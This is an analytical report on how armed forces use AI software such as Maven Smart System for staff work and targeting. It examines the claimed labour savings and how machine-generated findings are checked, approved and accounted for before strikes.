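# How armed forces use AI to cut staff work, check its output and account for targeting decisions

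## What military staffs do and what accountability means

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to do some of the reading, sorting and drafting that headquarters staffs have long done by hand. The software labels vehicles and buildings in drone video, pulls together reports about a place from separate databases, proposes targets and drafts plans. The best-known American example is Maven Smart System, the military's main AI-enabled software for intelligence and targeting. People are meant to review what such software produces before anyone acts on it. Whether they catch its mistakes, and who is held accountable when they miss one, depends a good deal on how a headquarters divides its work.

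### The staff and its reading problem

The commander of a large force cannot read every report, count the fuel and write the orders alone, so staff officers do most of this work. Staff work is the information gathering, analysis, planning and paperwork that lets a commander decide. NATO's *AJP-3*, the alliance's doctrine for running operations, describes informing the commander's decision as a staff's "main effort". Within a staff, intelligence officers study the enemy, operations officers run the current fight, and other sections handle future plans, supply and legal advice.

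Each staff section keeps what the US Army calls a running estimate, a continuous judgement of whether the operation is going as the commander intended and whether the next planned operation still makes sense. The commander should therefore receive conclusions with the reasoning behind them, but in practice often does not. According to an article distributed by DVIDS, the US military's media service, staffs hand over raw data without analysis. The US Army's *FM 6-0* (2014), a manual on how headquarters work, also warns that masses of data distract a staff from the few facts that matter.

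The basic design of a military staff is about two hundred years old. American University's *AI is About to Radically Alter Military Command Structures* (2025) argues that Napoleon would recognise a modern staff, and that headquarters have mostly coped with air, space and information warfare by adding people. Each addition creates more coordination work and brings a smaller gain than the last.

Adding people did not solve the reading problem either. CSIS, a Washington think tank, reports in its explainer *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* that during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan the United States had more cameras in the air than trained analysts to watch the video. Some drones filmed around the clock with nobody reviewing the footage. No precise military figures are public, so CSIS illustrates the scale with an estimate from Maxar, a commercial satellite company. Its chief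 technology officer estimated in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of Maxar's imagery. At that rate, the company would need about 31,000 analysts to review its images as fast as it collects them.

Staffs also spent much of their time gathering data. Radar, video, intercepted signals and documents sat in systems that did not exchange data, and analysts sometimes carried printouts from one terminal to another. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed the Pentagon's Project Maven, told an interviewer in 2026 that people used to spend 97 percent of their time getting the data together and 3 percent analysing it. His estimate was offhand, and he has a stake in what replaced the old systems, so the exact split is probably unreliable. But it seems right that gathering data took more time than analysing it.

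### One warehouse, from sighting to strike

The United States and NATO both organise attacks through a targeting cycle, the repeated steps of setting aims, finding and checking targets, choosing weapons, approving, striking and assessing. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) and NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) each divide the cycle into six phases, which can overlap. This section illustrates the phases with an invented target, a warehouse on the edge of a town, in a war where the enemy fires rockets from trucks.

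The commander starts the cycle, before anyone has noticed the warehouse, by setting an objective, in this case stopping the rocket fire. The commander also issues guidance on which kinds of target take priority, how certain an identification has to be, and who else may validate targets on the commander's behalf.

Then a drone films the building. Computer vision, AI that finds and labels objects in images or video, marks two trucks at the loading door as rocket launchers. An analyst agrees and makes a target nomination, a proposal to consider a particular person, object or place for attack. In the next phase, called target development, the analyst starts an electronic folder for the building, and colleagues add intelligence, planning details and legal information. They assess what the warehouse does for the enemy and how quickly the enemy could replace it. If the commander sees a high risk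 that the staff has misjudged the building's function, or suspects that civilians use it too, intelligence agencies can vet the target. A validation board then considers whether it fits the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, the standing orders on when troops may use force. If the warehouse passes, it goes onto a target list, with any restrictions written down. If the building turned out to be a clinic, it would belong on the no-strike list, the register of places that forces must not attack.

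In the third phase, specialists work out which weapons would destroy the rockets and estimate the harm to people nearby. If families live across the road, for example, the specialists might propose a smaller bomb. US doctrine requires these harm estimates but forbids anyone to base the decision on the number alone.

The commander's decision comes fourth. The commander usually approves, rejects or changes a whole prioritised list, on which the warehouse may be one line. Subordinate headquarters then assign aircraft and issue orders.

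During the fifth phase, mission planning and execution, the people carrying out the strike have to find the building again, determine its position and confirm that it is still what the folder describes. If the trucks have left and bakery vans now stand at the door, this is the last good chance to call off the strike. In the assessment that follows the strike, analysts ask whether the bomb hit, whether it destroyed the rockets, what else it damaged and whether to attack again. NATO's version also calls for a way of tracking civilian casualties.

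The process described so far is deliberate targeting, which staffs use when they have time. If the trucks are loading now and will be gone within the hour, the staff switches to dynamic targeting. This usually covers the current 24 hours and follows a shorter sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for the same general rigour but accept that the staff may know less about the target before the strike. A single aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons can complete nearly the whole sequence, with far less coordination and a shortened approval.

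### Decision support and autonomous weapons

The software that labelled the trucks is an AI decision support system, which uses AI to analyse data or recommend action and leaves the decision to a person. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, trace decision support back to the 1970s, when programmers wrote elaborate decision trees by hand. Developers now train systems on large amounts of data instead. Vision models pick out tanks and aircraft, and other models search intercepted messages. Large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text, summarise reports and draft briefings. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, a policy note for an international commission on military AI, finds that armed forces are adding such tools mainly to target development, capabilities analysis and mission execution. In the warehouse case, one model could spot the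 trucks, another could rank the available weapons and a third could write the page that the commander reads.

Draft United Nations wording from November 2024, which Dorsey quotes, describes autonomous weapons as systems that can identify or select a target and engage it "without intervention by a human user". This would include a munition that circles a town, recognises a launcher and dives on it unprompted, but not software that marks a warehouse on an officer's screen, however inaccurate the software is.

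Talks under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have dealt only with lethal autonomous systems since 2013, and the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 also covers autonomy in weapon systems. Dorsey thinks this focus on weapons has made decision support look safer than it is. People assume, largely without examination, that software errors are tolerable because a human will correct them. Dorsey also argues that recent conflicts show such systems selecting and even nominating targets, which could squeeze people out of those steps. The support for this in the note is thin, a France 24 report on Israel's Gospel system in Gaza, but the point about the assumption does not depend on it. The line between decision support and an autonomous weapon depends on where the machine stops, not on how much work a person does afterwards. An officer who accepts every recommendation within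 seconds is therefore still using decision support.

Wood and colleagues also caution that a fault in one kind of military AI may be absent from another. If a vision model mistakes a cement mixer for a launcher, for example, we learn little about how well a language model summarises a target folder.

### Approving, checking and answering

Approving an attack, checking the evidence for it and answering for it afterwards are separate tasks. Different people often do them, at different times, and any one can happen without the others. The standard reassurance about decision support, that a human makes the decision, does not distinguish between them.

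NATO uses the term "target engagement authority" for a commander's power to approve an attack, which the commander may delegate to subordinates if the operation's rules permit. Commanders are not the only people in a headquarters who make decisions, according to the U.S. Army manual. Staff officers make many lesser ones, so "a human" could mean a general or someone much more junior.

Verification means checking that a finding is true and current before anyone acts on it. The law of war requires attackers to do this where they practically can, and doctrine divides the work among staff. In NATO's scheme, intelligence staff run quality control, which assesses the accuracy of the supporting intelligence. Operations staff lead validation, which covers the commander's aims, the law and the credibility of the sources. Positive identification is reached when somebody is reasonably certain that a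 particular building at a particular location is a lawful target. It depends on both function and location, and a crew can get the location exactly right but the function wrong, as when a bomb lands precisely on a building that turns out to be a flour store.

American doctrine differs slightly. The Joint Chiefs of Staff define validation as a test against the commander's guidance and the law, and the definition doesn't mention source credibility. Analysts' work has to meet quality standards before a target reaches validation, but the outside check on what a building is really used for comes from vetting by intelligence agencies, which is optional and doesn't bind the commander. Under the doctrine, the agencies' answers are meant to clarify the risk, "not to reduce or share in" it, so a commander who approves a strike despite an agency's doubts carries the responsibility alone.

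Accountability is a duty to explain a decision to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. Under the 2014 edition of the U.S. Army manual, since replaced by a 2022 edition, commanders are responsible for everything their staffs do or fail to do, and they cannot delegate that responsibility. The rule is useful because it stops a commander from blaming a clerk or a computer, but it only identifies who owes the explanation. Accountability also requires someone with the standing to ask questions and a record detailed enough to test the answers against.

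Suppose the images of the warehouse were three weeks old, and a flour merchant had moved in since they were taken. The commander properly approved the list. The analyst checked the trucks in the picture correctly but never looked at the date. The strike killed the night watchman. A human made the decision at every stage, but nobody verified that the images were current. The commander is responsible under the Army's rule but may not know what went wrong, and if the software kept no copy of what the analyst saw, an investigator may never find out.

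### Looking less and checking more

Several advocates of AI in headquarters want it to make headquarters smaller. *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, by Jensen and Strohmeyer, argues that compact, AI-enabled staffs produce better options faster than large traditional ones and are harder for an enemy such as China to disrupt. It also says that people must stay to verify the machine's recommendations and take over if networks fail. The Pentagon's own AI office paid for the study and Strohmeyer works for Scale AI, an AI company. One would therefore expect a favourable view of the technology, which makes the study's support for human checks more convincing.

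The two recommendations are in tension. AI saves labour largely because people look at less. Software scans the video, and the analyst sees only what it flags. Verification requires someone to look, and for the warehouse it may require looking at the footage that the software did not flag. An hour of that footage showing bakery vans is better evidence about the building than another close view of the two trucks. Military doctrine already limited this kind of checking before AI was widely used. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against vetting every target because it would strain the intelligence agencies and leave too little effort for the risky cases. Software that proposes more targets makes that shortage worse unless the number of checkers also grows.

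The conflict may be avoidable. If Cukor's recollection is roughly right, most of the old labour went into fetching data, and a machine can take that over without anyone examining a target less closely. A staff that once spent 3 percent of its time on analysis could in principle spend thirty times as long on it, including on checking whether information is out of date or a vehicle is civilian, such as a bakery van. Commanders could instead use the time to work through more targets, or reduce the number of analysts.

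## What analysis AI takes over and how much labour it saves

Maven Smart System takes over much of that fetching. The software gathers data from many sources onto one map, labels what the images show and passes a target's details from first sighting to strike order without anyone retyping them. Officials and analysts have put numbers on the labour this saves, and the best known is 20 people doing the work of 2,000. The saving is probably large, but most of the numbers are less well supported than their frequent repetition suggests, and hardly any measure whether the targets were right.

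### How Maven spread

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 to help analysts with drone video. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee in 2026 that at the height of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, a typical analyst spent 16-hour days searching footage for tiny anomalies (Rev transcript, *Military Innovation Hearing*). Google was the main early contractor but declined to renew its contract after more than 3,000 employees signed a letter of protest in 2018 (Pigman 2026, *AI at war*). Palantir, a data-analysis company, replaced Google and built most of the Maven Smart System. The wider programme, which also supplies the vision models, is still called Project Maven.

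Cukor first sought support for an intelligence tool, but the project soon extended to targeting. *Rules of engagement*, Cullen's (2026) review of Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, calls better targeting the logical endpoint of better intelligence. The 18th Airborne Corps, an Army headquarters that deploys at short notice, adopted the software for its artillery. The corps' first test, in August 2020, "did not go especially well", according to *Beyond Targeting*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026). By 2022 the corps had made Maven central to its targeting.

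*Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reports that a contract in May 2024 then extended the software to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations around the world. A year later, the director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which then ran Maven's image analysis, counted more than 20,000 active users, four times as many as in March 2024, according to the trade site MeriTalk. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a Pentagon official who put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, and linked the rise to the war with Iran. These counts measure how far Maven has spread, but not how much work each person does with it. The Pentagon now treats Maven as permanent, and its 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for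 Maven and a companion system.

CSIS lists NATO allies among Maven's users. *Building the Tech Coalition*, an earlier CSET study (Probasco, 2024), reports that members of the alliance took part in one of the corps's exercises in 2023. The software can limit what each person sees by role and security clearance, which makes it easier to share a map with foreign officers. British and Canadian personnel have also tested other American planning software alongside US crews.

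### From drone video to a strike order

In the example of the warehouse with the rocket trucks, the drone video enters Maven alongside satellite images, radar data, intercepted signals and the positions of friendly forces. Manson reported, and CSIS repeats, that the version at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Industry sources told CSIS that the number has grown significantly since.

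Vision models search video and put a yellow box around each truck they detect. A person can then confirm or correct the label in the same program. The models make mistakes, and soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps noticed that accuracy fell when the weather changed.

The boxes appear on a shared map. The analyst can go straight from the video of the loading door to a radar image or a signals report about the same building, and an officer in another headquarters can see the same information. Stanley said in March 2026 that staffs used to do this work in "about eight or nine systems", with people moving detections from one to the next. Croxton (2026) reported in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* that by September the Pentagon's count was "six, eight, ten", so these are evidently rough guesses.

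If the trucks look like launchers, the analyst turns the detection into a target nomination, which Maven passes up the chain of command. An algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft or artillery units that could make the strike. The user can compare how soon each could attack, how far away it is and how much fuel it would need. Once a person approves, the software sends the target data and the fire order directly to the Army's artillery control system, which avoids another round of retyping and the errors that come with it. After the strike, analysts can watch the building through the same video feeds and store their damage assessment in Maven.

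Most of the labour saved along this route is searching, copying and comparing. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, describes Maven as a host for many tools that each perform or assist with a particular task. No single algorithm turns raw data into an approved target. The Pentagon's public demonstrations, as CSIS describes them, go almost directly from selecting a detected target to comparing weapons. They leave out the vetting, the legal check and the estimate of harm to nearby civilians. Real staffs presumably do more than a demonstration shows, but it is worth checking whether any claim about time saved includes those steps.

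### What language models add

In late 2024, Palantir connected Maven to Claude, Anthropic's large language model. Before that, an analyst had to know which menu or filter would find a fact. With a language model, the analyst can type a question instead, such as "Which other buildings in the district have received similar trucks this month?"

Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at NGA, told Manson that language models can also process thousands of detections from the vision models and find patterns over time. They can also help analysts interpret what an enemy intends and develop possible responses. At the warehouse, a language model might detect that the trucks arrive every third night, which no single image would show.

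Maven also has tools for paperwork, according to Palantir documents that CSIS reviewed. One answers questions about files that users upload, and another lets staff set up assistants with access to their organisation's information. A third helps with foreign disclosure, the slow process of working out which intelligence the United States may show to which ally.

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes a more consequential use, in which commanders can have the combined system list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. After a strike, the system can process the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. Ranking is a different kind of work from labelling. Analysts can settle whether a picture shows a truck by looking at it, but whether a radar station matters more than a communications hub depends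 on what the commander is trying to achieve. A model that drafts the ranking therefore takes over part of the analysis as well as the data gathering.

It is hard to say how well the models do any of this, because much of the public description comes from Palantir's documents and demonstrations. A much-cited 2023 demonstration showed features that the company was still planning. The model in use is also changing, as the Pentagon decided in 2026 to replace Claude after Anthropic refused to drop its limits on using the model for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

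### Twenty people against two thousand

The best-known productivity figure comes from Scarlet Dragon, the series of exercises in which the 18th Airborne Corps developed its version of Maven. Probasco wrote in 2024 that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people had matched the performance of the American cell that handled urgent targets during Operation Iraqi Freedom, which began in 2003. The earlier cell is widely regarded as the most efficient in US military history, and it had "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members".

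Probasco does not say whether the two cells matched on targets per hour, minutes per target or some other measure, and she gives no error rate for either. Her team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and attended one development exercise to learn how the Army had built useful software quickly. The study answers that question in detail, but it did not include a controlled test of the software's output.

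The settings differ too. The 2003 cell worked in a real war, while Scarlet Dragon starts with simulations and works up to live fire against practice targets, with no civilians living nearby and no enemy hiding launchers among civilian vehicles.

It is also unclear whom each figure counts. The phrase "benefitted from" suggests that the 2,000 included people who supported the cell from outside it. At least 21 companies helped to build Maven, and their engineers sat beside the soldiers during exercises, teaching them the system and collecting complaints. If the 20 excludes such outside supporters and the 2,000 includes their equivalents, the ratio exaggerates the saving. Some of the remaining saving has little to do with AI. The software gave artillery staffs direct access to satellite images and replaced manual requests with digital ones, which would have saved time even without a vision model.

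Later accounts state the figure more firmly. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco now describe 20 people in 2022 doing targeting work that had required 2,000, while CSIS quotes the 2024 passage and assigns the result to exercises in 2023 and 2024. These accounts all trace back to the same CSET research, so they do not confirm one another. Even if the comparison were wrong by a factor of five, the saving would still be very large. It seems reasonable to accept that a small cell using Maven can process practice targets very quickly, but not to treat "a hundredfold" as a measurement.

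The corps' deputy commander, Brigadier General John Cogbill, gave Maven a "C", a less favourable view than the slogan implies, according to AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps' 'Tricky' AI Journey*. Soldiers sometimes switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy fall, which Probasco treats as justified scepticism. Cogbill also said in 2024 that the corps could complete a "target pass", the digital handover of a target, in under a minute, according to C4ISRNet. That figure measures the speed of the handover, not whether the target is correct.

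Army leaders also aim to make 1,000 good decisions an hour on whether to choose or dismiss a target. The corps has not reached this goal, though commentators sometimes quote it next to the 20-person result as if it had achieved both. If 20 people shared the work equally and did nothing else, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

Other accounts broadly support Cukor's estimate that gathering data took up 97 percent of people's time, though the estimate doesn't measure output or accuracy. Lawfare's review of Manson's book describes Cukor keeping the names of al-Qaeda targets in Excel tables in Afghanistan after the September 2001 attacks. Air campaign planners have relied on spreadsheets and slides much more recently.

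### Targets processed and targets struck

The other widely quoted figures concern targets per day, but sources differ on whether the gains were in targets hit, targets processed or targeting speed. The Ukrainian news site Hvylya, drawing on an extract of Manson's book, reports that computer vision raised the number of targets American forces hit from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that language models raised it to 5,000. The figures come from officials at NGA, the agency that supplied Maven's vision models. GZERO Media (2026), drawing on an interview with Manson, reports the same 1,000 and 5,000 as targets the system could process. CSIS cites an unnamed NGA official who described a tenfold and then a fivefold gain in targeting speed.

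The 2026 war with Iran makes it possible to check the figure of 5,000 targets a day. The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. After three weeks the campaign had settled at 300 to 500 a day, according to CSIS figures that Pigman reports. An official White House count gives more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day, whereas 5,000 a day would have made 190,000. The 5,000 therefore cannot describe strikes in this war. It most likely describes candidate targets that the software can handle at some stage of the process. Aircraft and bombs still limit how many of those a force can attack.

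The low starting figure also looks doubtful. CSIS calls the first day's 1,000 strikes a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. But Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out that the US process for scheduling air attacks routinely handles hundreds of targets in each cycle, and they found no AI system managing the whole process. "Under 100" may be true of some smaller operation or unit. An opening day is also an unusual sample, since planners can prepare its targets long before the war starts.

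Stanley told Congress that Maven had enabled the 13,000 strikes and that "what once took days now takes seconds". He didn't specify which step. He can't have meant the whole process from guidance to strike, because the standard air planning cycle alone takes 72 hours. Finding a building on a map and pairing it with an aircraft might well take seconds. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to discuss Maven's performance in the war when AFP asked in April. Nobody has published an estimate of how many targets the same force would have struck without Maven.

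These totals do not measure how many targets were correct. The White House maintained that every target was a legitimate military one, but reporters documented destroyed civilian buildings, and the first day's strikes hit a school in Minab. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the casualty-monitoring group Airwars, examined early American use of military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced harm to civilians. Shabibi reports that harm rose after the technology arrived, though the timing alone does not show that the software caused the increase.

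The totals also don't measure how closely people checked the targets. Manson describes an artillery targeter who was sceptical of the system at first but came round to it, and then found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why it had flagged each target.

### Ammunition and air schedules

Stanley has said that the Pentagon's strength with AI is in tactical work such as striking targets. Harper reports that he told a conference in September 2026 that the Pentagon was not good at connecting its data on supplies and logistics, and that this mattered for a war lasting 90 or 180 days. Two CSET case studies cover this kind of staff work. Both describe software that does not yet exist, so the savings they give are forecasts.

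The first is ammunition, which artillery uses up faster when it finds targets faster. Planners currently forecast what the guns will fire, collect reports from every unit on what it has left, write an order and work out which trucks can carry the shells along which roads. They do much of this by email, chat and telephone, and the unit reports have a reputation for being incomplete and wrong. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose adding stocks, vehicles and routes to Maven, which already holds the target plans. The software could then keep a draft order up to date for a commander to review and produce a delivery plan in minutes. They expect this to free many people from collecting and cross-checking figures, but they do not estimate how many.

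The second case is the air tasking cycle, the 72-hour process that turns a commander's guidance into a day's flights. Staff spend about 24 hours building a ranked list of targets, 30 hours matching them to weapons and aircraft, and 6 hours writing the orders, with some overlap. The orders cover every call sign, radio frequency and refuelling rendezvous. The target list closes 36 hours before the flights begin, and adding a target after that can force changes throughout the plan. One of the two CSET researchers saw how much this delay frustrated General Tommy Franks, who commanded the invasion of Iraq in 2003.

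The proposed software would help with some of these steps much more than others. Scheduling aircraft, which now takes perhaps 12 to 18 hours, might take a few hours including human review. Writing the orders could become nearly automatic. But the two researchers doubt that AI would be reliable at choosing weapons and planning the individual attack, and they would have it only gather information for experienced planners.

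A single shared target list would also make it less likely that a headquarters plans from outdated information, provided that somebody enters the corrections. Because classified networks do not always connect, headquarters often keep separate copies of the list, and these come to differ. If one headquarters learns that a warehouse is now a clinic and moves it to the no-strike list, another could still be planning from an older copy that lists it as a target.

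The CSET study relies on a comparison with FedEx, UPS and Amazon, whose software reschedules huge numbers of deliveries every day. The comparison is mathematically fair, but those companies do not have an enemy shooting at their vehicles and jamming their networks, and they can see their own stock levels, which the military often can't. The researchers regard access to data as the main obstacle, because so much of it is kept in individual units' slides and home-made spreadsheets. They also warn that commanders who get used to fast answers may cut the people and time still needed for judgement, which would leave a headquarters less able to cope when the software fails.

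Ordinary office work has changed faster. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told the same House hearing that 1.4 million people had used genAI.mil, the department's general chat platform, in its first five months. They had entered 69 million prompts and built 100,000 agents, small programs that carry out tasks with a language model. That is about 49 prompts a person, or perhaps ten a month. These figures show that many people have tried the tools, but they give little indication of how many hours the tools saved. Some staff outside targeting have also used Maven. Williamson (2025), in *Contracting personnel use AI, Maven Smart System simulation during warfighter exercise*, describes contracting officers, who buy goods and services for deployed troops, using it in an exercise.

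### The Air Force's planning trials

The best public numbers on machine-made plans come from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) trials. In each trial, software teams get about two weeks to build tools for one planning task, and the Air Force compares the tools' results with those of human crews. Unlike most of the Maven figures, the DASH results include some measure of quality.

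After the first trial, in April 2025, the Air Force claimed a sevenfold gain in speed with no more mistakes than people made. In the second, that July, AI had to choose the best available weapon to use against an identified target. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that it made recommendations in under ten seconds, with accuracy "on par with human performance". Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

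That is about 300 solutions per problem, far more than any commander could read. According to the official account, one algorithm had a validity of 70 percent, and a single adjustment would have raised it above 90 percent. At 70 percent, someone would have to find the roughly 90 unusable solutions in every 300.

Major General Robert Claude was more cautious than the press release. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) quotes him as saying that the AI produced ten plans in roughly eight seconds, while humans produced three in about 16 minutes. He said that not all the AI's plans would have worked and that the errors were subtle, such as the wrong type of sensor for the weather. Such errors take more expertise and time to catch than absurd ones, and the eight seconds do not include the time spent checking.

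For the third trial, in September 2025, six companies and one Air Force team built tools to generate whole courses of action, and American, British and Canadian operators took part. The problems included rerouting aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a drifting warship. Henley writes in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own report, that the tools produced plans in under a minute and that 97 percent of the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid". People took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans met that standard.

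This is evidence that software can beat people at a planning task, in quality as well as speed. But the comparison is between the best of seven tools and typical human performance, and Henley gives no scores for the other six. She also doesn't say who judged the plans or how many they judged. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, called some of the machine outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point.

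Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme behind the trials, added caveats in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately chosen problems outside the crews' normal training and put the crews under time pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The crews also had to work with unclassified stand-ins for the systems and data they knew.

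Both sides received about 20 pages of briefing material. The people had to read and remember it under stress, and often couldn't. The company behind the best tool had reworked every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. The one-minute figure leaves out this human labour. In a real operation the guidance and the stock of missiles change from day to day, so somebody would have to keep repeating the preparation.

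Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use. Generating courses of action is also only one of the 13 steps the Air Force counts in producing an executable plan, so cutting that task from 19 minutes to one may not shorten the whole process by much. The Air Force has since run another trial, with a Space Force officer leading the crew. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, the Air Force's account of the trial, describes measuring in real time how crews performed with and without the tools, but gives no figures for speed or validity.

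## How a machine-generated finding is checked before a strike

After Maven marks two trucks as rocket launchers, American doctrine calls for a series of checks before anyone bombs the warehouse behind them. Each check tests something different, so an error that one would catch can pass all the others. The most detailed public rules are about ten years old. *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) drew attention to the newly disclosed *CJCSI 3370.01B* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2016), a 230-page manual on developing targets. A companion instruction (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2015) covers the no-strike list and estimates of civilian harm. Both documents set out what reviewers must establish, but they are older than Project Maven and don't describe what its screens show reviewers. Practice may also have changed since they were written.

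### Confirming the label

The analyst first looks at the image, the box around each truck and the label. These are enough to catch an obvious false positive, such as a cement mixer labelled as a launcher. A confidence score beside the label may not help much. Air Force Times reports that an experimental Air Force targeting model was right about 25 percent of the time in real conditions in 2021, although its confidence score was 90 percent. The general who described the failure attributed it to training on the wrong data.

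Analysts also make mistakes. In Pentagon figures that Bloomberg published in 2024, human analysts identified objects correctly 84 percent of the time, compared with roughly 60 percent for Maven. A person who sees the machine's answer first may also accept it too readily, which is known as automation bias. The 2016 manual requires a second analyst to review each target graphic (the annotated image that goes into the folder), and the graphic shows both analysts' identifiers.

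An analyst who checks only the software's labels can miss what it left unlabelled. Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* argues that the red cross, red crescent and other protected emblems appear to be missing from the data that developers use to train and test military models. This is an outside inference and may not hold for every system. Where it does hold, the software could mark trucks but miss a red cross on a roof, and an analyst would notice the emblem only by looking at the whole image.

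Next the analyst checks the finding against other sensors. A radar image might show that one "launcher" is a decoy, and an intercepted call might connect the drivers to a rocket unit. This catches errors peculiar to one sensor, but it fails when every sensor accurately records something innocent and the analyst misreads it. Before a drone strike in Kabul in August 2021, Americans watched an aid worker load water jugs into his car and believed they were explosives. The strike killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children. A second camera overhead would have shown the same jugs. Just Security raises the possibility that an algorithm flagged the car, but accepts that the public evidence cannot show how the target was selected.

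### Establishing function and date

Two launchers at a loading door suggest that the building stores rockets but do not prove it, so the analyst checks the building's function in the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), the US military's central database of foreign facilities. The building's record contains its coordinates, an identification number and a category code for its function. Quality controllers at the command then review the target folder and send it back with reasons if it falls short.

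If the commander asks for vetting, the file goes to the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), NGA and the National Security Agency. The agencies normally have ten working days to reply, or 48 hours if the command can justify the urgency. They assess nine elements, including location, function and sourcing, and vote to agree, agree with comments, disagree or abstain. The vote is on whether the description is accurate, and others decide whether to attack.

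Vetting can catch a mistake by the first staff about a building's function if, say, another agency holds intercepts of a flour merchant taking orders from the warehouse. Vetting cannot help if no agency has looked at the building recently. Under the manual's sensible rule, an agency with no intelligence of its own on the target should abstain. Otherwise, a commander could mistake four votes in favour, all based on one old report, for four pieces of evidence.

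The Joint Chiefs of Staff also ask commands to submit only about 20 targets per vetting session. At that rate, the 1,000 targets that American forces struck on the first day of the war with Iran would have filled 50 sessions. Preparing targets before a war leaves more time to vet them, but it also makes the age of the evidence more important.

The top of each target graphic must show when the image was taken and the intelligence cut-off date, which marks how recent the supporting information is. Each command decides how old that information may become. Once the information is older than the limit, the target comes off the list and should go through vetting and validation again. Under the 2015 instruction, images used for the civilian harm estimate should be no more than 90 days old, though the commander may extend this to 180 days if intelligence shows no sign of change nearby.

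These limits catch neglected files but are too loose to catch a recent change in a building's use. The images that didn't show the flour merchant were three weeks old, so they would have passed the 90-day test. The manual also reserves repeat vetting of current targets for when someone has observed a significant change in function, which a staff won't have done if it hasn't looked at the building.

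### When two checks count as one

Before any attack, even on an urgent target, the staff must compare the target with the latest no-strike list. The officer may see the protected sites as a layer on the map, and can then notice if the target is on the list or next to a hospital. The map will not show a protected building that nobody has added to the list.

One wrong entry in MIDB can undermine both the check of a building's function and the check against the no-strike list. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, commands start building the list by searching MIDB for a core set of category codes, such as those for hospitals, schools and places of worship. The same codes record what each building does. Suppose a barracks has become a clinic and nobody has changed its code. An analyst looks up the function and finds a barracks. A colleague then searches the no-strike list and finds nothing,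 because the search for medical codes missed the building. The folder now shows two successful checks that both relied on the wrong code. An outdated record of this general kind features in press accounts of the strike on the school in Minab.

Two checks give less protection when they rely on the same database. Suppose each check misses one wrong target in ten. Both will miss about one in a hundred if they fail for unrelated reasons, but still one in ten if both fail whenever the database is wrong, and a third search of the same record won't improve on that. Real checks probably fall somewhere in between. For example, a no-strike search can catch a mistyped coordinate even when it cannot catch a wrong code.

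MIDB has a code for food storage, and the 2015 instruction treats such buildings as protected, though in the less sensitive of two categories. But the code is not in the core set, so a command that built its list from the core codes alone could leave out a flour store even if it was coded correctly in the database. Commands may add more codes, and the instruction encourages them to consider local conditions.

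An independent check needs information from outside the database. The instruction provides for some of this by allowing diplomats, allies and other outside parties to report protected sites, by telephone or email if necessary. A command can protect a site before it has finished verifying the report. DIA is supposed to look for wrong codes and mismatched names, though it also manages MIDB.

Software could make outside information easier to use. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a Palantir tool that searches for schools, hospitals and housing near a target. It always searches the no-strike list, which can be out of date, and users choose the search radius, the other data sets and how many times to run the check. Palantir's engineers suggest adding phone locations, social media and material from aid groups. If a building recorded as a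 barracks now treats patients, recent photographs of them queuing at the door would contradict the record, but searching the no-strike list three times would only return the same outdated information. The article describes a company demonstration and gives no figures for how many civilian sites the tool finds or misses.

### Estimating harm, taking advice and approving

The first step in estimating civilian harm is to check whether the staff has positively identified the target. Specialists then ask what protected people or objects lie within the weapon's effects, whether another weapon or angle of attack would spare them, how many casualties to expect and whether the harm would be excessive. They work through up to five increasingly detailed levels of analysis, stopping when the estimated risk is low. This process can show that a bomb is too large to use on a residential street.

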